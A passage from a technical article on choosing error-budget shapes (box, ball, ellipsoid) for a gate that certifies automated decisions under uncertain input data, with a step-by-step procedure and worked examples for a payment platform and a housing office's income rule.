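Zhao and colleagues placed different shapes around the same forecast and found that a diamond-shaped set, which limits the total deviation over the week, was cheapest at every coverage level. An ellipsoid that followed the correlations came close, and the box became more expensive as coverage rose. Using a second model to predict the size of the errors did not consistently help. In a simulated knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a budget), the results for the three shapes differed by at most 1.5%, and the ellipsoid did worst.

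These studies support fitting the budget to the decision when the possible decisions are known. They give less support to making the shape more elaborate in itself, since much of the gain came from separate limits or a better forecast. None of them measured how many decisions a gate with fixed rules can certify.

### A procedure for choosing

An operator can work through the following steps in order.

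1. **Check which certificate is available.** The exact test for written linear rules works with any of the shapes. If the rule is a network with only a Euclidean bound in fixed units, use the ball. If the operator can retrain the network on rescaled fields, an ellipsoid is possible too. A verification tool that accepts only a range for each field favours the box. So does a system in which somebody may choose the errors and only separate limits are enforceable.

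2. **Find out how often the weights change.** If the rules are written, few and stable, fit the budget to them. If customers or agents can add rules at any time, the budget has to work for rules that don't exist yet, which favours one of the standard shapes.

3. **Count the past records with known true values.** Without any, use the stated tolerances as a box. Beyond the minimum of 19 for 95% coverage, a few dozen more give usable error scales. For a full ellipsoid in six fields, about 150 scale records keep the worst-direction error near 20%, and 600 keep it near 10%. In a longer version of the Criteo simulation, Shekhar and Howard found that samples of eight calibration records led to the same decision as the full set of 120 only 25% of the time. With 96 records, they always did.

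4. **Measure the error scales and correlations.** If the scales are nearly equal, the ball is good enough. In a four-field record with two scales of 1 and two of 1.2, the ball's penalty is at most 11% above the ellipsoid's and at most 8% below it. Larger differences favour the diagonal ellipsoid or the box, unless the rules depend mainly on the noisy fields. Strong correlations favour the full ellipsoid if the rules compare the fields concerned.

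5. **Calculate how sensitive each rule is to each field.** Use the effects to find each rule's effective number of fields, as in the worked comparison. Rules that depend on one field favour the box, and rules that combine several favour an ellipsoid.

6. **Try the remaining candidates on past decisions.** Count how many each would certify, using the scale records as described earlier. If two shapes are close, take the simpler one, then set its final radius on the radius records.

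The procedure of Zhao and colleagues resembles the last step but uses one sample for the provisional radii, another for comparing the shapes and a third for the final radius. They compare shapes by average worst-case cost. The closest equivalent for a gate is the certified share.

### Two cases

Suppose a payment platform lets several hundred merchants write their own approval rules and change them at any time. The rules are linear in six fields, so the platform can use the exact test. A fitted budget is impractical because it would need a new radius every time a merchant changed a weight. The platform has 800 past records and uses 201 of them to estimate the scales. The largest scale is three times the smallest, and the rules use accurate fields as often as noisy ones, so the ball is a poor choice.

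About 80% of the platform's decisions fall under rules that effectively depend on three fields, and the rest fall under caps on a single field. With independent normal errors, the ellipsoid requires 3.55 standard deviations of the score error for both groups. The box requires 4.56 for the rules on three fields and 2.63 for the caps. If the two groups have similar score errors, the box requires 4.17 on average, so the platform chooses the ellipsoid.

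Two of the fields are the invoice and order amounts from the earlier example. Many merchants compare them, so the platform adds their correlation to the six scales. With six fields in the record, this lowers the penalty for the invoice rule from over 100 euros to about 45. The gate can now certify invoices up to 5 euros above the order, where before it certified none. Rules that add the two amounts become stricter, so the platform counts the certified decisions under both versions before choosing one.

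Now suppose a housing office automatically approves an application if the household's income is at most 30,000 euros. The law defines income as the sum of wages, pensions and other payments. The office has 200 audited files. It has only this one rule, and the rule's weights rarely change, so the office fits the error budget to it.

The office can set the penalty without estimating any scales. For each of 99 audited files, it calculates how far the true income exceeded the recorded income, and it takes the 95th smallest value as the penalty. It uses the other 101 files as a check. If the three errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 900, 400 and 300 euros, the results with plenty of data would be as follows.

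| Budget | Penalty | Highest recorded income that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the rule | 1,694 euros | 28,306 euros |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | 2,878 euros | 27,122 euros |
| Weighted box | 3,821 euros | 26,179 euros |

When the ceiling rises next year, the office can keep the same penalty. If the law changes so that pensions count at only half their value, the office has to recalculate the 99 differences and choose a new penalty. It can do this in an afternoon if it has kept the error for each type of income, but not if it has kept only the totals.
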